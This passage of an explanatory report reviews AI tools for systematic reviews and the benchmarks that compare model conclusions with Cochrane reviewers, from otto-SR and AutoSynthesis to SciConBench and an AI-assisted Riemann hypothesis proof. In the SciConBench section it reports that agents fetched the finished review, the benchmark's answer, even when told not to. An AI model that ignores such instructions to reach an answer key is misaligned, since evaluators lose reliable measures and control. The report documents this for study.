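A conference abstract that Cao presented in May 2026 under the same title describes this as about 12 work-years of reviewing done in two days, with "superhuman performance". The revised preprint more cautiously describes the performance as "high" and explains that two people checked otto-SR's screening and extraction before the pooling. The new results therefore came from otto-SR and human checkers together, and the two days presumably exclude the checking.

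Critics question how far outsiders can verify the system. Lin and Yeh point out that the work is a preprint, that a language model judged some of the outputs, and that Cao and colleagues give no costs. Cruz and colleagues still list the work as a preprint in autumn 2026. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, compiled for health librarians, lists the tool as unreleased in 2026, and its compiler could not assess it without access. The system uses GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extraction, both now old, so a current version would probably do better. The 12 Cochrane reviews were public, so the models may have been trained on some of their reference lists. This is less of a concern for studies the original reviewers had not included.

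*Large language models for systematic reviews* (2026), a survey in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*, raises similar doubts about the whole field. It found that studies reported good results from the models but seldom described safeguards that others could verify.

### AgentSLR and ReviewPilot

AgentSLR, which Padarha and colleagues released in 2026, automates reviews in epidemiology. It comes with PERG, a dataset taken from reviews of dangerous pathogens by a group at Imperial College London, so other teams can test their systems against the same experts' decisions. *ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses PERG to compare AgentSLR with the team's own system. The screening test had 5,614 records on Lassa, Nipah, SARS and Zika, of which the experts had included 854. In the extraction test, the systems had to find details such as the type of disease model and the routes of transmission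 in 178 papers.

ReviewPilot beat AgentSLR at both screening and extraction with each of three models. Its best F1 was 0.776 for screening and 0.788 for extraction. The screening score averages the F1 for included and excluded records, and a system that rejected everything would score 0.46.

The comparison favours ReviewPilot in some ways. Xue and colleagues refined ReviewPilot's screening method and prompts based on scores from the same records as the comparison, and they ran AgentSLR with less reasoning than its developers had chosen. Each system also ran only once per model. Although the models were recent and included OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, even the best scores are well short of what a reviewer would accept without checking.

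ReviewPilot stores a reason for each screening decision and a quotation for each extracted value, and it labels a value "verified" if the quotation appears in the paper. As with the citation checkers, this shows that the quotation exists but not that it supports the value. Keeping accurate records is also difficult. Cruz and colleagues audited two runs of their own review system and found that the number of papers changed as one agent passed its work to another, and that some decisions reserved for a person had been delegated or never recorded.

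### Testing AutoSynthesis's claim of agreement

*AutoSynthesis* automates the whole process from a question to a pooled estimate. Its developers tested it on whether messages written by language models are more persuasive than those written by people, which experts had addressed in a 2025 meta-analysis. The system found only 28 candidate records and ended with 8 studies, which supplied 20 effect estimates. Its pooled effect was 0.143 standard deviations in favour of the models (95% interval 0.059 to 0.226), compared with the experts' estimate of 0.020.

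The developers argue that the two results are broadly similar because the intervals overlap and the difference of 0.123 is within 0.20, a tolerance that earlier researchers used to compare reanalyses.

The difference is small in practice. With an effect of 0.143, a randomly chosen reader of the model's message would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of the human one about 54% of the time. With an effect of 0.020, the figure is just over 50%.

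But a reader of the automated review would conclude that language models are more persuasive than people, while the experts' review shows an effect close to zero. AutoSynthesis's interval excludes both zero and the experts' estimate of 0.020, which is nearly three standard errors below the system's estimate. The tolerance is too wide to detect this disagreement. Around an estimate of 0.020, any estimate from −0.18 to 0.22 counts as agreement, even one showing that people were clearly more persuasive. In the three-trial example, the estimates with and without trial C differ by 0.13, so they would also count as agreeing.

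AutoSynthesis was not necessarily wrong where it differed from the experts. Five of its eight studies were also among the experts' seven. Of the other three, one came out after the experts' search and another was on a website they hadn't searched, so both may be legitimate additions. The third measured which messages people preferred, not which persuaded them, and the experts' lead author judged it irrelevant. AutoSynthesis also missed two of the experts' studies, one because its search didn't find it and the other because it couldn't download the article.

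The developers attribute the gap mainly to these differences in the choice of studies, but the extracted numbers also differed. Among the seven effects that appear in both analyses, the correlation was 0.69, and the trend line had a slope of 1.62, where perfect agreement would give 1. The leave-one-out check mentioned earlier could not have caught two of the problems here, because they were studies that the system had missed and the check covers only the studies it included.

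### What review bodies allow

Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which publish reviews in health, social policy and the environment, issued a *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* in November 2025. It allows reviewers to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. It also requires them to keep people in charge and to report any use in which AI makes or suggests judgements. *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* (Flemyng, 2026) repeats these expectations on Cochrane's behalf and adds that the reviewers remain responsible for the result.

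The bodies rely on detailed guidance called RAISE, short for Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis. Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a summary by a company that sells a review tool, gives its reading of the 2026 version stage by stage:

| Task | Position in RAISE, as Nested Knowledge reads it |
| --- | --- |
| Search | Only for exploring a topic or adding to a conventional search |
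| Screening | Allowed if reviewers validate the tool within the review |
| Data extraction | Allowed with human review and an evaluation in the new field |
| Bias assessment | Only as a supplement to human judgement |
| Pooling results with a language model | Not acceptable |
| Interpreting or summarising results across studies | Not recommended |

The list is stricter for tasks that involve several papers than for tasks that involve one. Language models may write code to pool results if a reviewer who understands the analysis checks it, but they may not combine the results themselves. Thomas and Hair give the reason in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*: "Summarisation is not synthesis". Nested Knowledge takes this to mean that a synthesis also has to establish whether the studies can validly be combined and whether the result is robust, and that a model that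 summarises text does neither.

There is no agreement on how accurate a tool must be. Cochrane is running a trial to find out, using updates of its own reviews. It chose Laser AI and Nested Knowledge from 48 submissions but stresses that this isn't an endorsement. otto-SR, which also applied, scored 7 out of 10 for compliance with RAISE, above Laser AI's 6, but Cochrane's methods group weighed other criteria too and ranked it lower.

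*Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, by Gartlehner, describes a study that will compare each tool with people working alone on 10 to 15 reviews. The study will drop a tool if its screening sensitivity is below 80% or is very unlikely to be as high as 95%. For data extraction the corresponding figures are 90% and 98%, and the tool may make major errors in no more than 3% of cases. These limits come mostly from a survey of what users expect. The pairs of researchers in the otto-SR study had a screening sensitivity of 81.7%, less than two points above the lower limit. The University for Continuing Education Krems, where Gartlehner leads the project, gives its end date as 30 November 2026, and no results seem to have appeared yet.

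Companies make most of the tools, which also raises concerns about independence. Gartlehner declares that RTI International, one of the two institutions where he works, bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024, and that he has no personal ties to either company in the trial. Retraction Watch reports in *‘Disappointed’: Cochrane journal asked researchers to publish article, then retracted it* that a Cochrane journal invited Nested Knowledge's chief executive to write about the company's system, published the paper, and withdrew it a few months later over conflicts of interest, although the team had declared its shares in the company.

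Cochrane's editor-in-chief argues in Nature's *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews* (2026) that current tools are far from ready for mainstream use. So far, Cochrane has found that the time spent training the tool and its operators makes each review take longer than it would by hand. This is nearly the opposite of the claim of 12 work-years of work in two days, partly because the two claims measure different things.

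The editor would rather use AI to build a shared database of all the studies on a topic such as malaria treatments, with people checking the entries. Reviewers of treatments for children and for adults could then use the same screened studies and extracted numbers instead of each repeating the work. One round of checking would serve many reviews, so it could be more thorough than any single team could manage. But an error that got through would reach every review that used the database.

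## Machine conclusions compared with expert reviews

The RAISE guidance advises against using a language model for the last step of a systematic review, deciding what the results mean together. Two benchmarks compare models with expert reviewers on that step. MedEvidence gives a model the studies that a Cochrane review used, and the model has to reach the reviewers' conclusion. SciConBench gives a system only the question, so it also has to find the studies.

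### Handing the model the right studies

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, built MedEvidence from 100 Cochrane reviews published between 2014 and 2024. Annotators turned individual findings into 284 questions about whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The model reads the studies behind the finding, in full where the licence allows it and otherwise as abstracts, and picks one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. "Insufficient data" means no study allowed the comparison, while "uncertain effect" means the reviewers had data but couldn't draw a conclusion from them.

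One of the reviews, on cholera vaccines, pooled two trials that compared two doses of the vaccine Shanchol with a placebo over two years. Vaccinated people had 0.24 times the risk of cholera in one trial, 0.55 times in the other, and 0.36 times in the pooled result. The answer for that finding would be "lower". Either trial alone gives the same answer, so a model could get it right by reading only one.

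Polzak and colleagues tested 24 models, all now out of date. DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% of its answers right, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. Guessing among the five possible answers would score 20%. Without the studies, DeepSeek V3 scored 32.4%, so reading them raised its score by 30 percentage points. Larger models did better up to about 70 billion parameters and only slightly better beyond that. Models that reason before answering did not consistently beat those that don't.

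The researchers also had DeepSeek V3 answer each question from one study at a time. When every study alone led it to the right answer, the model got 92% of those questions right from the full set. When no single study did, it got 41% right. Retrieval is enough for the first group, since any one study gives the answer. In the second group, a right answer has to come from the studies together, so the model was probably integrating them some of the time.

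The gap between 92% and 41% exaggerates the difficulty of combining studies, though, because some questions depend on a single study. For those, the model reads the same text both times and will usually repeat its answer, right or wrong, which raises the 92% and lowers the 41%. The models also had trouble with single studies, and all of them answered fewer than 60% of the one-study questions correctly.

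### Treating weak evidence as strong

Cochrane reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence for most findings, from high to very low. The models matched the reviewers' conclusions more often as the certainty rose. The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", which they seldom chose.

One question with the answer "uncertain effect" concerned a trial in English schools during the Covid pandemic that compared daily testing of pupils' contacts with ten days of isolation. The trial found almost the same rate of symptomatic infection in both groups (ratio 0.96, interval 0.75 to 1.22). The reviewers called the effect on all infections uncertain because many test results were missing and the interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", citing the figure for symptomatic infections although the question was about all infections.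 None of the 24 models got this question right.

Every model also gave the wrong answer on whether methylphenidate reduces fatigue in people with Parkinson's disease. In the only trial, fatigue fell significantly in the drug group but not in the placebo group, and DeepSeek V3 concluded that the drug works. The reviewers compared the two improvements and found no difference. For example, if fatigue fell by 6 points on the drug and 4 on the placebo, each with a standard error of 2.5, the first fall would be 2.4 standard errors from zero, which is significant, and the second would be 1.6, which isn't. But the difference between them would be only 2 points, with a standard error of about 3.5, so it could easily be due to chance.

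Polzak and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to summarise each study's design and population and to grade its evidence. The models still did worse on weak evidence, and DeepSeek V3's overall score dropped by nearly 20%.

Some of these errors depend on how the reviewers worded their conclusions. The annotators recorded "no difference" when the reviewers reported no significant difference, and "uncertain effect" when the reviewers wrote that the uncertainty was too great. Two careful teams could describe the same wide interval either way, and the models often confused these two answers. The models may therefore judge evidence somewhat better than their scores suggest, but they still chose the more confident wording far more often than the reviewers did.

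The finding that models tuned for medicine did no better than general ones also needs careful interpretation. One medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1 70B, got 60% of the questions right when all the studies were abstracts, close to DeepSeek V3's 64%, but only 3% when they were full papers. It had a small context window and often failed to give its answer in the required format, which counted as an error. It probably struggled more with long texts than with medicine.

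For a human comparison, three outside clinicians each answered 20 randomly chosen questions using the same material the models had, taking about ten minutes per question. They got between 13 and 15 right, or 72% on average, about nine points above DeepSeek V3. With so few questions, that gap could easily be due to chance. The original reviewers had spent months on the evidence, and it may be impossible for anyone to match them every time from a few abstracts.

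### Blocking the finished review

MedEvidence does not test search, and its reviews were old enough that the models could have read them in training. SciConBench avoids both problems. Jung and colleagues take each question from the objectives of a Cochrane review and use the reviewers' conclusions as the reference answer. The benchmark had 9,214 questions in October 2026.

A system working on SciConBench can search Google, search the text of open-access papers, and open web pages. In the clean room, a filter checks what these tools return before the system sees it. The filter blocks the review itself, newer search results, and every web page that contains the word "Cochrane".

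Blocking a page for a single word can exclude useful papers that mention an unrelated Cochrane review. The researchers therefore checked 150 tool outputs by hand, half of which the filter had removed. About 7% of the removed outputs were harmless. The filter missed about 3% of the real leaks, such as news reports about a review, but it caught every copy of the reviews themselves. So the clean room probably removes little legitimate evidence.

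Without the filter, agents fetched the finished review even when instructed not to. For most systems, the filter acted on between half and four fifths of their Google searches.

### From a paragraph to single facts

Jung and colleagues score individual statements, which they extract using language models. The models split each sentence, replace vague words such as "this treatment" with what they refer to, restore missing comparisons and conditions, and remove irrelevant or repeated statements. For example, the sentence "The drug raises the marker in people under 60, but the evidence in older people is very uncertain" would become two statements, one for each age group. Two doctors checked 469 statements and judged 96% of them faithful to the original sentence.

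GPT-5.4-mini then labels each of the system's statements as supported, contradicted or not supported by the review, and checks whether the system's text covers each statement in the reviewers' conclusions.

The penalty for a contradiction is small in a long answer. Suppose a short answer makes 10 statements, and the review supports 6 and doesn't mention the other 4. If the review contradicted one of those 4 instead, precision would fall by a tenth, from 0.60 to 0.54. GPT-5.1's clean-room conclusions contained 53 statements on average. At that length, the same change lowers precision by only about 2%, even if the contradicted statement is that a harmful treatment works.

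### Scores on 268 new reviews

The main test used 268 reviews published after January 2025, the latest training data cutoff among the original models. The table gives the average F1 for each system.

| System | From its weights | Open search | Clean room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o3 deep research | | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| OpenAI o4-mini deep research | | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
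| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research (100 reviews) | | 0.351 | 0.237 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| DR Tulu | | 0.175 | 0.145 |

The best system's score fell by a third in the clean room. Perplexity's figures are less certain than the others because Jung and colleagues could not apply their own filter to its products and had to rely on Perplexity's search settings.

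Searching for evidence in the clean room added almost nothing to the models' scores. GPT-5.1 scored 0.332 from its weights alone, nearly as much as the best system in the clean room. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about the same with and without a filtered search, and the other two general models did slightly worse with it. Four open models that the researchers tested later showed the same pattern. The new reviews cover many older trials, and Cochrane regularly updates its reviews. A model may have been trained on an earlier version, and updates seldom change the conclusion, so some of the score from weights may also come from retrieval.

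The systems also did far less work than a review team. In the clean room, GPT-5.1 made about 13 searches and page visits per question, o3 deep research made 15 and Gemini 3 Pro made 6. A review team may screen thousands of records and read the included studies in full. When a system opened a web page, it received a summary written by GPT-5-mini, which may have left out conditions stated on the page. The low scores reflect this limited effort as well as the models' ability to combine what they read.

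Nearly all the systems did worse on reviews of treatments, which made up 89% of the sample, than on other kinds, such as reviews of how a disease develops. Jung and colleagues suggest this is because treatment reviews require combining estimates from several trials. That explanation fits the results on pooling and counting, although the sample included only 30 reviews of other kinds.

### Newer models

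In September 2026 the researchers ran seven newer models in the clean room, on 185 reviews published since July 2025.

| Model | F1 | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.411 | 0.450 | 0.440 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.324 | 0.463 | 0.284 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.323 | 0.402 | 0.329 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.321 | 0.430 | 0.295 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.312 | 0.481 | 0.264 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.299 | 0.372 | 0.300 |

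The seventh model scored 0.319. GPT-6.1 Sol was well ahead, mostly because more of its statements matched the review. Claude Opus 5.5 covered more of the reviewers' conclusions than any other model, but it had the lowest precision and declined to answer 5 of the questions. No model scored above 0.49 on any of the three measures.

The rise from 0.337 to 0.411 is only a rough measure of progress, because the two sets of reviews differ. The newer models may also have trained on some of the older reviews in their set, so part of the gain may come from memory.

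### Errors in finding and errors in concluding

To find out where answers went wrong, Jung and colleagues read 20 randomly chosen system logs. In 18 of them, the system made mistakes in drawing its conclusion, and in 6 it searched badly or chose poor sources. Some logs showed both. With so few logs, the true share with errors in drawing conclusions could be as low as about 70%.

The bad searches favoured older studies over newer and better ones, or brought in studies of the wrong patients or treatments. In the faulty conclusions, systems claimed that a treatment works when the evidence was "very uncertain", or gave precise effect sizes that appeared in no source they had read. Some systems overstated the certainty even after they had retrieved the finished review. Those systems failed to restate a single source accurately, so not all of the 18 logs show a failure to integrate several sources.

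In a separate set of 30 conclusions, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that high-quality evidence shows the DASH diet, which is designed to lower blood pressure, prevents heart disease. The reviewers had rated the evidence on heart attacks, strokes and deaths as low or very low certainty. MedEvidence shows that models also overstate the certainty of evidence when given the right studies, so better search would not fix the problem.

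Other errors are harder to classify. On surgery for bleeding in the brain, o3 deep research wrote that large trials and meta-analyses had found no statistically significant improvement from early open surgery. The reviewers concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths. Jung and colleagues count the system's answer as an error in the direction of the effect. But several trials can each find no significant effect while their pooled result shows a benefit, and the reviewers' finding was not limited to early open surgery. The system's sentence may be accurate about the trials it names and still mislead a reader deciding whether to operate.

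### How far the scores can be trusted

A true statement that the review doesn't mention counts against a system. This matters because unsupported statements are far more common than contradicted ones. In the clean room, the review supported 45% of o3 deep research's statements, contradicted 6%, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 49%. Some of that 49% must be correct background. The judging model also saw only the review's abstract and plain-language summary, so it would mark a statement as unsupported if only the body of the review confirmed it.

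True facts that the reviewers didn't mention don't lower recall, since it measures only the share of the reviewers' conclusions that a system reproduced. For o3 deep research, recall was 0.342, which would give an F1 of only about 0.51 even with perfect precision. The penalty for unmentioned facts therefore explains part of the low scores, but the systems also left out most of what the reviewers considered important.

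Expert judgement is also an unreliable reference. Two doctors agreed on 69% of the 129 statements they labelled for precision and 83% of the 119 they labelled for recall. After a third doctor settled the disagreements, GPT-5.4-mini matched the final labels 83% of the time for precision and 90% for recall. It sometimes failed to recognise that two medical terms meant nearly the same thing, which would unfairly lower a system's score. If such errors affect all systems about equally, the ranking of systems is more reliable than their scores.

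There is also no independent human score to compare with. When Jung and colleagues submitted the reviewers' own conclusions for 100 reviews as if a system had written them, the F1 was 0.95. This shows that the scoring method gives a high score to a right answer in the same words, but not what a second team of experts would score after reviewing the same question from scratch. They would choose different details to mention and might disagree on some findings, as the clinicians in the MedEvidence test did. They would almost certainly score below 0.95, but nobody has measured whether they would score 0.8 or 0.5.

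The reference conclusions can also be wrong or out of date. When otto-SR and its human checkers redid 12 Cochrane reviews, the statistical significance of the result changed in three. A system that found a trial the reviewers had missed, and drew the right conclusion from it, would lose points on SciConBench.

### Three consumer products

Jung and colleagues also put the 268 questions to Google AI Overview, Google AI Mode and OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians whose company reports more than 200 million AI health consultations. They asked each product for a one-paragraph conclusion and applied no filter.

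| Product | Precision | Recall | F1 | Answers with at least one contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenEvidence | 0.580 | 0.541 | 0.522 | 51% |
| Google AI Overview | 0.508 | 0.367 | 0.384 | 56% |
| Google AI Mode | 0.443 | 0.380 | 0.361 | 59% |

These scores are best compared with the open-search column for the other systems, where o3 deep research reached 0.508. The finished reviews were online, but a product may not have opened the right one, so an answer that contradicts a review can come from a missed source or a misreading. The questions were also more precise than most patients would type, and vaguer ones might get worse answers.

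The share of answers with a contradiction depends heavily on how long the answers are. Only 3% of OpenEvidence's statements contradicted the review, the lowest rate of any system tested. But its answers contained nearly 30 statements each, so about half of the answers included at least one contradiction.

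## Predictions and connections that no paper states

MedEvidence and SciConBench score a model against conclusions that experts have already written. Researchers who think that models do integrate a literature can reasonably ask for a different test. They argue that if training has compressed a field into a network's weights, the network should contain the regularities behind the field's sentences, such as which interventions tend to have which effects, and so it should predict results that nobody has published. It should also connect findings from distant specialities, since it has trained on more of them than one person has time to read. Predicting a new result rules out the simplest form of retrieval, because no paper yet states the answer.

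### Choosing the real abstract

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes BrainBench, which tests whether models have "seized on the fundamental patterning of methods and results" in neuroscience. Each question shows two versions of an abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience*, and the task is to pick the original. The other version still reads coherently but has a changed result, such as "increases" where the study found "decreases".

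The models did not have to write an answer. The researchers counted a model as choosing the version with the lower perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to the model:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gives to the first token, p₂ to the second, and so on through all n tokens. Suppose two versions of a 300-token abstract differ in a single word, and the model gives "decreases" a probability of 0.3 and "increases" 0.03. If the probabilities of the other tokens stay the same, the "decreases" version has a perplexity less than 1% lower, and that small difference determines which version is chosen.

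The models, all from 2024 or earlier, picked the original 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for neuroscientists and 50% for random guessing. The neuroscientists who rated themselves most knowledgeable about a question's topic reached only 66%.

The abstracts dated from 2023, so some might have been in the models' training text. Luo and colleagues checked this by comparing each abstract's perplexity with how far zlib, a compression program, could shrink it. A memorised text, such as a famous speech, is very predictable to the model even though it contains little repetition for zlib to compress. The abstracts did not show this pattern. The models also did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, although the early papers were more likely to have appeared in their training text as preprints.

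When the models saw only the sentences containing the altered result, their scores dropped sharply, so they had been using the background and methods as well as the wording of the result. But all of that information was in one abstract, and abstracts usually open by summarising the relevant earlier findings. BrainBench shows that a model can tell which result fits a given background, but not that it could have assembled that background from the literature.

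*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* combined the judgments of 171 neuroscientists with those of the models, giving more weight to whichever was more confident. The combination did better than the models alone, even though the experts were less accurate than the models. This works only if more confident judgments are more likely to be correct and different questions are hard for the experts and the models.

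### Predicting 405 experiments

Real experiments seldom have only two possible results. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about what an experiment would find, based on physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. Two fifths were multiple choice, about a third asked for an explanation in words, and the rest asked for a number within a range experts considered acceptable. The researchers switched off web search so the models couldn't find the papers.

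The 15 models got between 14% and 26% of the questions right. Experts answering questions in their own subfields got about 20%. The lowest model scores are close to chance, since guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone would earn 10% to 13% overall if each had one right option.

The researchers also gave the models background facts that experts had chosen, mostly from earlier studies that the paper cited. These facts raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. Most models did worse when they first wrote their own background than when they had none, and adding it to the experts' facts rarely helped.

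When asked directly, every model could answer questions on more than 70% of the experts' points. Yet nearly all the models predicted better when the prompt restated the points they could already answer questions about than when it gave only the points they couldn't. As in the two-hop experiments, a fact could be in a model's weights without affecting an answer that depended on it. The experts had already decided which facts were relevant, the part of integration that the models had trouble with.

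The experts could also tell which of their predictions to trust. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated impossible to answer without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time however confident they said they were. They did better on questions the experts had rated predictable, but their own ratings didn't reflect this difference in difficulty. A laboratory that wants to skip unnecessary experiments needs to know which predictions are reliable more than it needs a few extra points of accuracy.

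### What newer models can foresee

The newest models tested in SciPredict, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, ran a later test on machine-learning experiments. In their benchmark, a model or human expert designs a series of experiments to solve a research problem, and a fixed coding agent runs them. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 of these experiments, given each one's description and the results of earlier experiments in its series.

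A prediction's scaled error is its error divided by the average size of the change between consecutive earlier scores. If a series went from 0.60 to 0.64 to 0.62, the average change is 0.03, and a miss of 0.02 has a scaled error of 0.67. Predicting a repeat of the last score gave an average scaled error of 0.608, and predicting a repeat of the best score so far gave 0.561. Chance variation in training and scoring sets a floor of at least 0.211. Models have closed about half the gap between 0.608 and that floor, which puts their average scaled error near 0.41.

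Current models can predict some of what an experiment will show, beyond what earlier experiments already suggest. But their prediction error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and at that rate models would close 90% of the gap around 2030. Models have improved much faster at choosing experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same result as the best human attempts in less than half the computing time. Perhaps good experimenters, human or machine, rely less on predicting each result than on learning quickly from it.

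Results in biology are similar. The models that Igoe and colleagues tested gave poor probabilities, but the probability each one put on the correct answer rose as it saw more related results, so the models were using the evidence. The small model that the researchers had trained to give better probabilities was also better at choosing what to test next, gaining about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as the best commercial model.

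A model that understood why an experiment should work ought to predict better after writing the reason down. *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DeepSeek V4. In one study the model forecast how a change to a program, such as a more detailed description of each molecule, would affect the program's ability to tell which chemicals trigger a biological response. The average error was 0.0206 with only a description of the change, 0.0204 with the model's explanation added, and 0.0202 with an explanation written for another case. Repeated forecasts agreed more closely when the model had either explanation, so explanations made the model more consistent but not more accurate. In a separate check, the error did fall when the researchers supplied their own explanation, describing a mechanism they knew to be at work.

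### Fish oil and cold fingers

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed two groups of medical papers that hardly cited each other. One group reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers close up, tended to have thicker blood and platelets that clumped more readily. The other reported that fish oil made blood thinner and platelets less likely to clump. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, which no paper had suggested, and called such unnoticed links "undiscovered public knowledge".

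This has the same structure as the drug, marker and disease example, with blood thickness as the marker. Swanson connected the right papers but missed an exception. A small controlled trial in 1989 found that fish oil helped patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but not those whose Raynaud's came with another disease.

Swanson's method became known as literature-based discovery, and for decades researchers automated it by looking for terms that two separate literatures share. Language models can propose the links in plain words and give reasons for them. In 2025 Google's AI co-scientist suggested existing drugs for a form of leukaemia, and some of them slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The same year Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse, proposed treating dry macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss, with the glaucoma drug ripasudil, and tests on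 cultured retinal cells supported the idea. Both results come from cells in the laboratory, so they are much weaker evidence than the fish oil trial, which tested patients.

It is also hard to show that such a link is new. Earlier research had connected the enzymes that ripasudil blocks with macular degeneration, though it had not proposed this use of the drug. The co-scientist's best-known success was explaining how certain genetic parasites of bacteria spread between species. It proposed that they use tails from several kinds of virus, which a group at Imperial College London had found in experiments but not yet published. A 2023 paper from the same group had already shown that the parasites take viral tails. The system still had to infer that tails from several kinds of virus let the parasites spread between species, but this was a much smaller step than Swanson's.

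### Finding the paper that a project needs

A system has to find a second literature before it can connect it to the first. In *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 184 computer scientists which earlier papers had helped, or could have helped, 207 of their recent projects. The researchers rewrote each project as the question it started from, without the solution, and added narrower questions from particular subfields, for a total of 894 questions. A system then had to find the helpful papers among about 191,000 that had appeared before the project.

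The table gives the share of those papers that each system placed in its top 20.

| System | Project's central question | Subfield questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 embedding search | 37% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 agent matching word patterns | 6% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 agent with an embedding search tool | 37% | 43% |
| o3 deep research agent | 33% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 agent with an embedding search tool | 51% | 49% |

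Kim and colleagues mostly used old models because the models' training data ended before any of the projects were published. Claude Fable 5.1 probably trained on many of the finished papers but still missed about half of the answers. The Qwen search may have an advantage on the subfield questions because it also helped pick the uncited candidates that the scientists judged.

Search engines do poorly here for the same reason that the marker study was hard to find. The helpful papers were no more similar to the questions than related papers that the scientists had rejected. About half of the helpful papers came from outside the project's subject area, and the finished papers didn't cite 44% of those that answered subfield questions. Rewording the question with a language model didn't help consistently, and letting an agent read beyond abstracts changed its score by at most 4 points. But when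 a newer agent, built on Gemini 3.7 Flash, was also given the finished paper's reference list, its score on central questions rose from 39% to 74%, so the agents' main difficulty was working out what to look for.

People may not agree on which papers to choose either. On one project, co-authors who marked about seven papers per question picked 43% to 60% of the papers the first author chose. The best system's top five included 24% of them, but the co-authors knew how the project had turned out and probably chose from a shortlist.

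A model that has useful components available can often combine them. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature for the ideas behind 540 solutions that models had submitted in their benchmark. Some solutions only tuned a known recipe, a few altered a published component, and others combined published components in a way that the search did not find in the literature. These combinations made up most of the runs that were at least half as efficient as the human experts.

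By this report's definition, a new combination that works is integration, at least in a field where an experiment can confirm it within hours. None of the 540 solutions, or of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs, contained a new component. The human experts didn't invent any components either, and 72% of their submissions combined published ones.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

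A striking connection in 2026 came from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns how closely the distribution of the prime numbers follows a smooth pattern. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the Lean community certified the next day that the code proves the hypothesis. AI had proved a weaker version a month earlier, and human experts had already worked through that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

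In an announcement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge traces the argument to work by Sergei Stepanov. Mathematicians had already proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, which are number systems built from polynomials, and Stepanov found a simpler proof. His method bounds the number of points by building a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, so there can be at most 1,000 points. But if the polynomial has a tenfold zero at every point, there can be at most 100. These repeated zeros, called zeros of higher multiplicity, make the bound tight enough to be useful.

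There is no obvious way to get multiplicity with whole numbers. According to Alpöge, the proof imitates it with a chain of theta lifts, an established tool for turning one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift stands in for one unit of multiplicity. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, or 1,000 lifts when X is a million. Alpöge describes this as one of tens of equally astonishing suggestions.

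Other mathematicians' accounts suggest that the proof draws on a much wider range of work. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio described it as drawing on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. On a first look, Terence Tao found arithmetic geometry in it, along with much of the Langlands program, a large body of theory linking whole numbers to symmetric functions. Some of the sources were only weeks old. Mowshowitz notes that Alpöge's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so the proof also built on work by another company's AI.

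It is too early to say exactly what the proof needed. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked it as the least "digested" of three AI-assisted results announced that day. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Alpöge's outline makes no sense to specialists, one of whom wrote that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, that lists the published results the code uses. It reduces the central inequality to 13 hypotheses but proves none of them outright.

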